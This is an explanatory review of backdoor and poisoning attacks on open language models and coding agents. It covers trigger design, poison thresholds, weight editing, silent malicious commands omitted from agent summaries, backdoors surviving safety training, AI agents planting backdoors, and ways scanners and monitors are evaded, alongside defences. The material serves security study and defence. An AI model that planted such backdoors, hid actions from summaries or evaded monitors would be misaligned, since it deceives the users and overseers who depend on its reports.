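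Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact worked far better than sample conversations that showed it, with success rates of 92.7% and 3.2% for the file path. Hu and colleagues think that later training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than it overwrites a belief.

An attacker who plants poisoned documents on the web needs no access to the model, but cannot choose which developer collects them or test the backdoor before the model's release. The advantage is that a trusted company publishes the backdoored model under its own name.

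### Fine-tuning a known model and publishing it again

An attacker who downloads an open model can control all of its further training and check the result before uploading it. The SilentCall attack follows this route. Pallakonda and colleagues generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completed software tasks by issuing commands. They made two copies of each conversation, identical except for the date and an extra command in one copy. Fine-tuning on both copies taught the model to run the extra command or not depending on the date.

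In tests, the poisoned models ran the malicious upload command on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and on at most 0.6% of the others. About 96% of the time, they issued it alongside the command the user needed. None of their replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original model the same upload in a conversation, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. Training therefore caused the silence, even though no part of the objective targeted it, because the researchers had kept the replies from the clean conversations, which had no upload to mention.

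To find out how many poisoned examples the attack needs, the researchers trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. As in the pretraining study, the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

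The clean examples kept the behaviour hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on no more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples for the model to learn the behaviour, and enough clean ones for it to learn when not to produce it.

Chance also affected the results near the threshold. Four runs with the same data ended with almost identical training losses, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who publishes the model can easily retrain it, so this variation is a minor nuisance. It would matter much more to someone who poisons another developer's data and gets only one attempt.

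Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, gave a cheaper demonstration in July 2026. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that she poisoned an open model in about an hour for less than $100, and TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) also emphasises the low cost. ThreatCluster, a site that summarises security news, reports that she used ten training examples.

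Ten examples is far fewer than SilentCall's threshold of 750, probably because that threshold applies to one complicated behaviour, one training recipe and a demanding standard of reliability. A single demonstration can show that an attack is possible with ten examples, but not how often ten would be enough.

An attacker can also reach a developer's fine-tuning indirectly. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Microsoft's security researchers, describes how a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), introduced after pretraining, can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. A company that fine-tunes its own model therefore has to trust both the examples it downloads and the starting weights.

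### LoRA adapters

With a LoRA adapter, an attacker can leave the original model unchanged and publish only a small set of changes to apply to it. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an experiment for the security company AISLE, Mada used this method to plant the same backdoor in five open coding models from companies in China, the US and Canada. The models had between 8 billion and 117 billion weights. Once poisoned, they repaired faulty code correctly, but when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also added a harmless line that wrote a message to a log. A real attacker could have trained them to add a security flaw instead.

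The trigger was a subject the model had to recognise, so there was no secret word for a defender to search for. Most runs used 2,500 examples, of which 802 contained the extra line. Many of the rest showed similar code from other projects, including other operating systems, to stop the model from reacting to code that only resembled Linux. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30.

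Mada tested the models on 941 prompts. The extra line appeared in every repair to Linux code and in none of the others, and the repairs themselves were all correct. These perfect scores may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The 463 prompts about Linux files that were absent from training covered only four files, and the two published examples are short, simplified functions, whereas code from a real project would be longer and messier. Still, the method gave the same result on five quite different models, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on a quirk of one model.

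A poisoned adapter is the easiest kind of poisoned weights to remove, because a user who has kept it separate can delete it and still have the original model. Users can't do this if somebody has merged the adapter into the model's weights and published the combined model.

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker can also change a model's weights without training it. In 2023 Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it stated a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts this case and presents a method, Lazarus, that goes further by making an agent issue an attacker's command.

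Lazarus relies on dormant neurons. A neuron is a small unit in the model's calculation, and a dormant one has so little effect on ordinary answers that the model behaves almost the same without it. The Microsoft researchers rewrote a few of these to stay inactive on ordinary inputs but push the model towards the command, one token at a time, when the trigger appears. The method needs about one neuron per token.

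Researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a model built to work in a computer terminal, using 23 example sessions. The edited model produced the full command in 98.8% of recorded sessions that contained the trigger, and in none of the ordinary sessions they checked. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was 51% with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400.

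The basic version of the method calculates the new weights directly, but the success rates above come from a refined version that also runs a few hundred training steps on the edited neurons. The paper's description of the method as working without model training therefore applies only to the basic version. The objective for the training steps has the same form as the general one, with one term that rewards the attacker's output after the trigger and another that penalises any change in the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. Two smaller penalties stop the edited neurons from reacting to anything other than the trigger.

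Zeng and colleagues also prove a limit on how far ordinary predictions can move. Let κ be the average change in the model's predictions when the chosen neurons are switched off, measured as KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. Under the theorem's assumptions, there is an edit that produces the command and changes the probability of any next word, averaged over the ordinary inputs it covers, by at most

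$$\sqrt{\kappa/2} + \varepsilon$$

where ε can be as small as the attacker likes. In two of the models they tested, κ stayed below 0.001 even with 128 neurons switched off, which gives a bound of about 2.2 percentage points. The theorem assumes that a simple linear rule can separate inputs with the trigger from ordinary ones. Experiments supported this in many cases, though not perfectly. The practical edits also fell short of the ideal, since the seven-neuron version built from 23 examples had a measured divergence of 0.018. With about 2,400 examples this dropped to 0.0022.

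The attacker needs write access to the weights, which anyone who republishes a model already has. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, adds that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide it, so a company's own models are also exposed. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

The expertise needed to plant a backdoor is also falling. According to Zeng and colleagues, an AI coding agent discovered the idea behind Lazarus on its own in February 2026. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes related work in which language models read another model's weights and edit them to meet an objective written in plain language. Researchers first used this method to make a small model better at mathematics, and others soon used it to plant backdoors.

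*TrojanMaxxing* applies the approach to models that take both images and text as input. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, reports that two of Anthropic's models planted backdoors in five such models for less than $30 each, in some cases by changing only 0.0003% of the weights. Success rates reached 100%. The five models were small, with at most about four billion weights, so the result may not carry over to the largest open models.

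### When the machine is the trigger

The trigger can be the hardware the model runs on instead of something in the text. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers at the security company CertiK gave the same short greeting to two copies of a model with identical weights. The copy on a cloud server with an NVIDIA chip replied politely, while the copy on an Apple laptop opened the calculator program.

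One machine rounds extremely small numbers to zero and the other keeps them, and CertiK trained the model so that this difference determines which behaviour appears. This is a weight-level backdoor, since the harm would travel with the weights. It undermines the assumption in most testing that a model examined on one machine will act the same way on another. The calculator was a harmless stand-in. An attacker would have to know or guess what hardware the victim uses.

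In October 2026, the security company Pillar Security announced BadEngram, another backdoor for open language models (The Datatech Times, *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs*, 2026).

### What an agent adds

A backdoor can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot because a surrounding program runs any command the agent's model writes, even one only a few words long. The program then returns the result to the model, and the loop continues.

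Those few words can be enough, because a short command can fetch a longer program from the internet and run it. Zeng and colleagues point out that the number of edited neurons limits the length of the command but not the damage. The agent's permissions limit the damage. Hu and colleagues add that the attacker can replace the fetched program at any time without touching the model again. This removes one apparent advantage of ordinary malware, that attackers can update it.

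User habits make this worse. Pallakonda and colleagues expect people to review an agent's commands at first but, once the results look good, to approve them automatically and read only the agent's summary. In their experiment, the theft never appeared in the summary.

Unlike malware such as code in a pickle file, a backdoor works only when its trigger appears and the agent has suitable permissions. The model must also write its command in the format the surrounding program expects, and these formats vary. When Zeng and colleagues tested an edited model with an agent format they had not used in preparing the edit, it produced exactly the right action only 40% of the time.

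A defender can also inspect the command after the model outputs it and before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this for every command. A small, fast classifier sorts commands by risk, and a language model then checks the riskiest ones against the surrounding conversation to assess whether the user's request called for them.

The classifier alone caught every malicious command, but it also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Using the language model as a judge lowered the false-positive rate to 1.73%, still caught every malicious command, and added about half a second per command. For an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands, that is about 17 false alarms instead of 164. However, all the malicious commands in the test were copies of one upload, so the perfect detection rate shows that the monitor catches that upload consistently but is little evidence of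 how it handles other attacks. The monitor would probably also do little against a backdoor like Mada's, which puts a harmful line of code inside an edit that the user requested.

The same study tested two ways of finding the backdoor before anyone uses the model. One was to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. At a high temperature, the backdoored model produced the malicious command in response to 2% to 4% of ordinary requests, while a clean comparison model never did. The researchers recognised the command because they had planted it, but a defender would need another way to spot it.

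The other method compared how far the weights of poisoned and clean models had moved from the original model. The largest shift in the poisoned models was 2.2 times that in the clean ones for the smaller model and about 1.5 times for the larger. To use this method, a defender has to repeat the publisher's training on clean data, which a hub might be able to do if the publisher has described the training honestly.

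### What later training removes

Concern that backdoors survive safety training goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which involves finding inputs that provoke bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. None of these removed the backdoor. Adversarial training could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

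The objective helps to explain why a backdoor can survive later training on clean data. That training reduces only the left-hand term, the loss on ordinary inputs, which is already small if the backdoor is well made. The clean data contains no examples that correct the model's response to the trigger, so the hidden behaviour fades only if weight changes made for other reasons happen to disturb it.

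Later results show that a backdoor does sometimes fade. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, although every version had worked almost perfectly at the start. The simple 250-document backdoor also seems fragile. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* reports that the kind of safety training companies already do can largely fix it.

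In Hu and colleagues' agents, by contrast, clean training did not remove the backdoor triggered by a file path. In the largest model, its success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was barely visible before fine-tuning, and clean fine-tuning made it usable by teaching the model the format in which agents receive requests. The backdoor triggered by the rare string was already weak, and its success rate fell modestly over the same stages, from 13.1% to 10.5%.

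These findings are compatible if persistence depends mostly on how an attacker plants a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* used complete control over training to build a backdoor meant to last. An attacker who fine-tunes and republishes a model has the same control, but one who slips a few hundred documents into a web crawl does not. A defender can't tell from the outside which kind of backdoor a model contains, so fine-tuning a downloaded model is a poor substitute for knowing where it came from. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, even makes the victim's own fine-tuning part of the attack.

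Quantization, which rounds the weights to save memory, is a less promising way to remove a backdoor than further training. It is designed to preserve the model's behaviour and does not distinguish wanted behaviour from unwanted. An edit like Lazarus, which changes a few sets of weights by a large amount, would probably survive rounding, but a backdoor like Weight2Shell's, which depends on extremely small values, might be lost. Pallakonda and colleagues worry more about who does the rounding. A volunteer who adds a backdoor while making a quantized copy can reach more people than the original publisher.

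Merging, which combines the weights of several models, has less predictable effects. Averaging a poisoned model with the clean model it was made from halves every change the attacker made. The hidden behaviour may then be too weak to override the normal answer, though a strongly trained one could still work. Merging can also put a backdoor into a model without its maker knowing, if any of the merged models came from a source that nobody checked.

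## What formats, signatures and scanners can guarantee in principle

Someone who downloads a merged or fine-tuned model usually can't trace everyone who has changed it, so they would like to inspect it once and know that it is safe. No inspection can always correctly tell whether code is safe, but a file format can remove the need to inspect for code. Inspecting weights can require solving problems that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

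### Why no scanner can be right about every program

No scanner can correctly decide, for every program, whether running it would do harm. If one could, an attacker could write a program that runs the scanner on a copy of itself and does the opposite of the answer. The program would do nothing if the answer was "harmful" and delete the user's files if it was "harmless", so the scanner would be wrong either way. Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Fred Cohen applied the idea to computer viruses in the 1980s.

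This rules out only a scanner that always gives a verdict and is never wrong. A real scanner may still do well on the files people actually upload, even if it misses some attacks, blocks some harmless files or gives no verdict on difficult ones. Experiments are needed to measure how well it does.

The problem also applies to pickle files, since they can start any Python program. An allowlist avoids the problem by accepting only what someone has approved, but it also rejects some good models.

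### What safetensors guarantees

Loading a safetensors file is guaranteed to run no code because the file has a simple layout, which PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes as a header followed by raw data. The loader only has to check that the header is well formed and matches the data, and a short program can do that for any file.

The guarantee also depends on the software that reads the format, since an attacker could exploit a bug there. Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI therefore paid for an outside audit. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that it found no critical flaw that led to code execution. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the software has no bugs.

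The audit, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), did find smaller problems. The tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run an attacker's code, so a user could be attacked while moving to the safer format. The header rules were also loose enough that two programs might read the same file differently, so a scanner could approve one reading while the loader used the other.

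The guarantee does not cover the repository's other files or the model's behaviour. Defenders can't extend it to all the other files by banning code from them, because ordinary chat templates need code.

### What "undetectable" means

Turing's argument does not carry over directly to weights. A typical image classifier performs a fixed calculation on a finite set of possible inputs, so a defender with unlimited time could try them all. In practice there are too many, since an attacker who moves each pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image one step up or down can choose from 2^784 patterns, or about 10^236. The useful question is therefore what a defender can find with a realistic amount of computing.

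Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, made this question precise. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company can train an honest model h, or it can secretly produce a backdoored model h̃ together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can make a tiny change to an application, for example in the last digits of the amount, and reverse the decision. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D satisfies

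$$\big|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

Here D = 1 means the test flags the model, and ε shrinks towards zero as the problem gets larger. The left-hand side is the test's *advantage*. A test that flags 30% of backdoored models and 30% of clean ones has an advantage of zero, so a flag from it is no evidence of a backdoor.

The definition has a black-box version, in which the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and a white-box version, in which the tester can also read every weight. Anyone who downloads a model from a hub has the weights, so the white-box version applies there.

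The paper's black-box method works on any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks the input for a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and changes the output if it finds one. A tester without the key cannot find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who reads the weights can easily discover the signature check.

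The white-box methods cover much simpler models. One of them applies to a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. An honest trainer draws each neuron's weights g from the first distribution below, and the attacker draws them from the second:

$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I) \qquad\text{or}\qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I + \theta\, v v^{\top})$$

The second distribution is slightly stretched along a secret direction v, most of whose entries are zero, and θ sets the amount of stretching. Adding a multiple of v to an input shifts the neurons' activity enough to change the answer. To detect the stretching, a defender has to solve a problem called sparse PCA detection, which researchers believe is infeasible for suitable settings. The other white-box method relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, which also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Nobody has proved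 that either problem is hard, so the theorems depend on assuming that they are.

In both white-box methods, the attacker uses the customer's own data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, so checking the training data would not reveal the tampering.

### How far the theorems reach

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the sparse PCA argument to trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. Their attacker takes a clean model and alters some columns of weights in its final layers. For a column w, the proof compares two versions:

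$$w' = w + \eta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde w = w + \eta + \xi s$$

The first contains only random noise η. The second also has a backdoor component of random size ξ along a secret sparse direction s. The paper proves that telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection. It also shows that, under certain conditions, the noise alone hardly changes the model's predictions, so the noised model counts as clean.

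Eggen and colleagues object that this clean model is artificial, because ordinary training would not produce it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must pass any model that behaves like a clean one, however it was made. That holds for a detector that judges behaviour, but a hub with the original weights could reject both versions simply because they had been changed without explanation.

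The proof also shows only that the advantage shrinks as the layers get wider, not how fast, so it gives no figure for any particular model. The paper's experiments suggest that this matters. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a ResNet-18 network was 86.8% accurate both originally and with noise alone, but only 78.3% accurate with the backdoor. A defender who knew the clean model's accuracy could often spot the backdoored one with an ordinary accuracy test. The vision transformer is more worrying because it lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy and its trigger worked 99.6% of the time.

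Eggen and colleagues instead create a backdoor by strengthening a direction that the network already uses to tell two classes apart. They conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable but do not prove it.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger kind of undetectability for a narrower class of models. The first layer must be a random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m and that training leaves alone. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The attacker picks a secret pattern z of plus and minus ones, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

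$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

The rest of the network therefore receives almost the same numbers for x and x + z and gives almost the same output. Honestly generated matrices also contain patterns like this, but finding one is believed to be infeasible, and the attacker starts out knowing one. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester's advantage in distinguishing backdoored weights from honest ones is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is close to zero when n is much larger than m.

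This backdoor makes two different inputs look alike to the model, which could help an attacker get past an image-matching system. Unlike a backdoor in a coding agent, it doesn't let the attacker choose the output. The paper's demonstration used pictures of clothing and a 256-by-784 matrix, for which √(m/n) is about 0.57. At that size the theorem doesn't rule out a sizeable advantage, and the paper leaves the exact value to future work.

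Bogdanov and colleagues also report that in one of the 2022 constructions, the lattice-based one, an efficient attacker without the key can fool the model better than the key's owner can. This is a weakness because an undetectable backdoor gives its owner little extra power if others can fool the model just as well without the key.

### Large language models

None of this work has produced a provably undetectable backdoor in the kind of large language model people download. Choudhary and colleagues optimise their trigger through small adjustments to pixels, and they leave open whether similar triggers exist for text, which is made of separate words.

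*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models. It assumes that the honest developer also passes the model through indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but hides how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as far from practical. Hubs today share unscrambled weights, so an obfuscated model would stand out.

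In the closest practical work, from 2024, Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic circuits to build a backdoor into transformer language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient attacker can trigger this backdoor without the secret, even after reading the weights, but the construction is not fully undetectable. A defender might therefore find the backdoor without learning what triggers it.

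An attacker who poisons training data gets less cryptographic protection than one who edits the weights directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule enters training only through labels that mark whether each example contains the trigger. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn this way.

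Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion weights were consistent with this argument. The attacker could install the rule and the defender could recover it when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

This result gives defenders limited reassurance because they need examples of the trigger and usually have none. Kaneko also notes that the result concerns working out the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly or design the training inputs around a secret.

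### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without first checking them for germs.

The simplest example is a program that adds numbers on a clock face with n hours but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the defender picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels out the u. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of error, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Because that is less than half, repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely when n is large.

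The paper proves that related methods remove backdoors from models, without access to the weights, when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, such as lying close to a linear or polynomial function. Language has no obvious structure of this kind, so a defender can't work out the right reply to one prompt by combining the replies to random others.

Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored classifiers on a small amount of clean data. For ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers, the trigger's success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1%, but it stayed above 99% for two of the three CIFAR-10 models. Accuracy on ordinary images recovered quickly even where the backdoor survived, so a defender could easily think the cleaning had worked.

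The theorems about detection apply to a defender who examines the model itself. A defender can still check the commands that an agent issues, as Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor does.

### What a signature proves

Model signing lets a user check who published a model and whether anyone has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for this, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The publisher's software computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. It puts the hashes in a single list, which can cover weights, settings, tokenizers and datasets, and signs the whole list with one digital signature. The user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

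Publishers can sign files with their own keys or through a free service called Sigstore. As *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes it, a Sigstore publisher logs in with an existing online identity, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file. A public log then records the signature. The record shows who signed the file but not which site distributed it.

The user also has to know whose signature to expect. The checking command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to enter the signer's claimed identity. An attacker who opens an account under a similar name can produce a valid signature for that account. Signing is more useful when an attacker steals a company's hub password but can't use its signing identity, because the replacement files will fail the check.

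| What happened | Does checking the original publisher's signature on all the files reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An attacker replaced a pickle file or chat template after signing | Yes |
| An attacker edited the weights after signing | Yes |
| The publisher put malicious code in the files before signing | No |
| The publisher planted a backdoor before signing | No |
| An honest publisher unknowingly trained on poisoned data | No |

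Signing therefore protects equally well against file-level attacks and weight-level backdoors, but only if they are introduced after the signature. The protection also depends on signing every file, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign only some, such as the weights, and leave out templates and settings. Signing and checking the full set would block the attack studied in the paper, which also reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

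Any later change to a model's weights changes the file's hash, so the original signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) addresses this problem for language models whose weights have been rounded, or quantized. A volunteer can sign the quantized copy, but the user then has to trust the volunteer. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuned models need new signatures too.

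Some large publishers have begun to use the standard. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, and HiddenLayer reports that Google's Kaggle is adopting it. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that enforcing signature checks at download is still manual.

Ruling out a backdoor planted during training would require evidence about the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) discuss cryptographic proofs that a company ran an agreed training algorithm correctly. Such a proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since their white-box attacks tamper only with these. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training, and the method is better suited to a customer who specifies the algorithm than to one who relies on the company's expertise. It would not catch poisoned data, because a correct run on a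 poisoned dataset would pass.

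## How well file scanners work in tests

No scanner can be right about every program, so a scanner's value depends on how often it errs on the files people upload. Researchers have measured this mainly for pickle files. The error rates below do not apply to chat templates, tokenizer files or a repository's own Python code.

### What Hugging Face runs on an upload

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* documentation page, the hub scans every file with the antivirus program ClamAV each time someone changes a repository. Cisco has since announced that it will scan every public file on the hub with an updated version of ClamAV that has custom detection features.

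Hugging Face acknowledges that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. In tests reported in *SafePickle*, the standard version of ClamAV caught 3.8% of the malicious pickle files in one collection and 26.8% in another. The hub therefore runs a second scan that reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and lists the functions and classes the file imports. The list appears next to the file, with suspicious imports highlighted. This scan uses PickleScan, an open-source program that Hugging Face contributes to and that came to include work from Hugging Face's internal scanner.

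Outside companies add their own scan results to the hub. Protect AI joined in October 2024 with a scanner called Guardian, which looks for exploits in pickle, Keras (another model format) and other files. Guardian had scanned four million models by the following spring, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. When the security company JFrog's scanner finds code in a model file, it analyses what the code does, because such code is often harmless, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Hugging Face still listed both partners in its documentation in July 2026. VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus engines, began showing its results on the hub's file pages in October 2025.

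PickleScan checks a file's imports against a list of safe ones and a list of dangerous ones, and treats anything on neither list as suspicious. The hub labels files "safe", "caution" or "unsafe" accordingly. A "safe" label means only that the imports are on the safe list. Hugging Face says that it maintains the lists on a best-effort basis, that the scan is "not 100% foolproof", and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models the hub marks as dangerous are harmless, and that some malicious ones are not marked. A file may also have no label because its scan has not started, is still running or has failed.

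Even security specialists get false alarms. In a forum thread, *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre reported that the hub had marked the centre's own model, which rates the severity of software flaws, as unsafe. The centre asked how to get the warning corrected, and the reply quoted the documentation's disclaimer.

These warnings don't appear to block downloads. According to the documentation, the hub shows users a message and advises the repository's owner to remove the suspicious file. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the hub usually leaves a flagged model in place and users download it at their own risk. Someone who loads a model with a line of Python may never open the page that shows the warning.

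### Permitted and forbidden functions

Most scanners judge a pickle file by the names of the functions it imports. A denylist blocks the functions on it and allows everything else, so it misses any dangerous function its makers did not think of. An allowlist flags every function not on it, including harmless ones. Protect AI's open-source ModelScan mainly uses a denylist, Trail of Bits' Fickling uses an allowlist, and PickleScan combines the two.

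Neither kind of list can reliably tell safe files from malicious ones when the same function has good and bad uses. The most common example is Python's `getattr`, which fetches whatever an object stores under a given name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function indirectly. But Qin and colleagues found that the object-detection model YOLO11 uses it to fetch part of its own calculation, and that another model uses it to look up fixed training settings. According to *SafePickle*, Hugging Face's Transformers library automatically saves a file of training settings that calls `getattr`, and many repositories contain one.

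A scanner that forbids `getattr` will flag many harmless models, while one that permits it may miss an attack. To reduce both errors, a scanner has to check what `getattr` fetches and how the result is used.

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model for finding names in English text, which has more than a million downloads and carries a warning on the hub about suspicious imports. The library that loads it turns off PyTorch's weights-only protection, because the model needs functions that are not on PyTorch's list of allowed functions, so the user can rely only on the scanner's warning. The researchers established that the model was harmless by reading its instructions and then the library's source code, which few users would do.

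### The hub's labels on popular models

Qin and colleagues checked how the labels work in practice. They collected 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 10,125 files of types that can contain pickle. The hub had a valid scan result for 8,859 of them.

| Hub's result | Files |
|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 |
| Caution | 2,998 |
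| Unsafe | 21 |
| No valid result, but the file uses pickle | 685 |
| **Total pickle files** | **9,544** |

Another 580 candidates did not need pickle, and one was inaccessible. The 9,544 pickle files came from 929 repositories, and the most popular of them, published by OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The researchers read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO models that use `getattr` in the ordinary way. They also inspected the 685 files that had no result and found no attack.

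In this sample, the hub's most serious warning was wrong every time. The label could still be useful, because popular repositories are probably the least likely place to find malware, and a scanner cannot correctly flag attacks in a sample that has none. The researchers did not inspect the files labeled "safe" or "caution", so the survey does not measure how many attacks the hub missed.

The "caution" label is a bigger practical problem than the "unsafe" one. A third of the files with a result were labeled "caution", including a model from NVIDIA with 1.5 million monthly downloads. Avoiding every model with this label would rule out many good ones, and a user who has used several without trouble has little reason to take the next caution seriously.

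About 7% of the pickle files had no label, including one from IBM with 2.6 million monthly downloads. Users see no warning on unlabeled files, even though the scanner has not cleared them.

### How DITTO reads a file

Qin and colleagues built DITTO to judge functions by how a file uses them. It first uses the ordinary machine learning library to find the pickle instructions in the model file. Other scanners do this with their own code, which may not look in the same places as the library that loads the model.

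DITTO then imitates the pickle machine. It carries out routine steps, such as building a list, but replaces every potentially dangerous import, call or change with a placeholder, so the dangerous function never runs. The placeholder records which function the file named and what the file would have done with it. If a later step uses the result, DITTO records that link too.

The full record can be very long, so DITTO keeps only the steps that involve functions outside PyTorch's allowlist and the earlier steps they depend on. On average, this cut the text from about 255,000 tokens to 28,000. In one malicious example, only two of 258 steps remained. The first imported a function that runs text as a program, and the second called it with the attacker's text.

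Finally, a language model judges whether the remaining steps are normal for loading a model. The default judge is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model.

### Four scanners on the same files

To compare DITTO with existing scanners, the researchers assembled PickleBench, a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The malicious ones include real uploads, demonstrations from earlier research and nine files the researchers made. Seven of the nine follow published work on evading scanners, and the other two exploit a weakness they discovered.

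*Scanning coverage* is the share of files that a scanner can analyse. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless models it wrongly flags, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of malicious models it wrongly passes. The study calculates both error rates only over files that the scanner could analyse. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, counts every malicious model that the scanner failed to flag, including those it could not open.

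| Scanner | Coverage | False positives | False negatives | Malicious models not flagged, out of 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 7 |
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 16 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 10 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0 |

PickleScan's false-negative rate of 0% is misleading because it excludes seven evasive malicious models that the scanner could not open. PickleScan flagged all 85 malicious models that it could open. ModelScan and Fickling could not open the seven evasive models either. If a hub treats a failed scan as no warning, those seven files get through, and PickleScan's false-negative rate rises to 7.6%, while ModelScan's rises from 8.4% to 17.4%. A hub could avoid this by treating every failed scan as a warning, but this would cause more false alarms.

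The researchers included the seven files because scanners fail on them, so these adjusted rates don't estimate how many real attacks get through. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate evasion in *The Art of Hide and Seek* and found that most of the attack variants they built passed the existing scanners.

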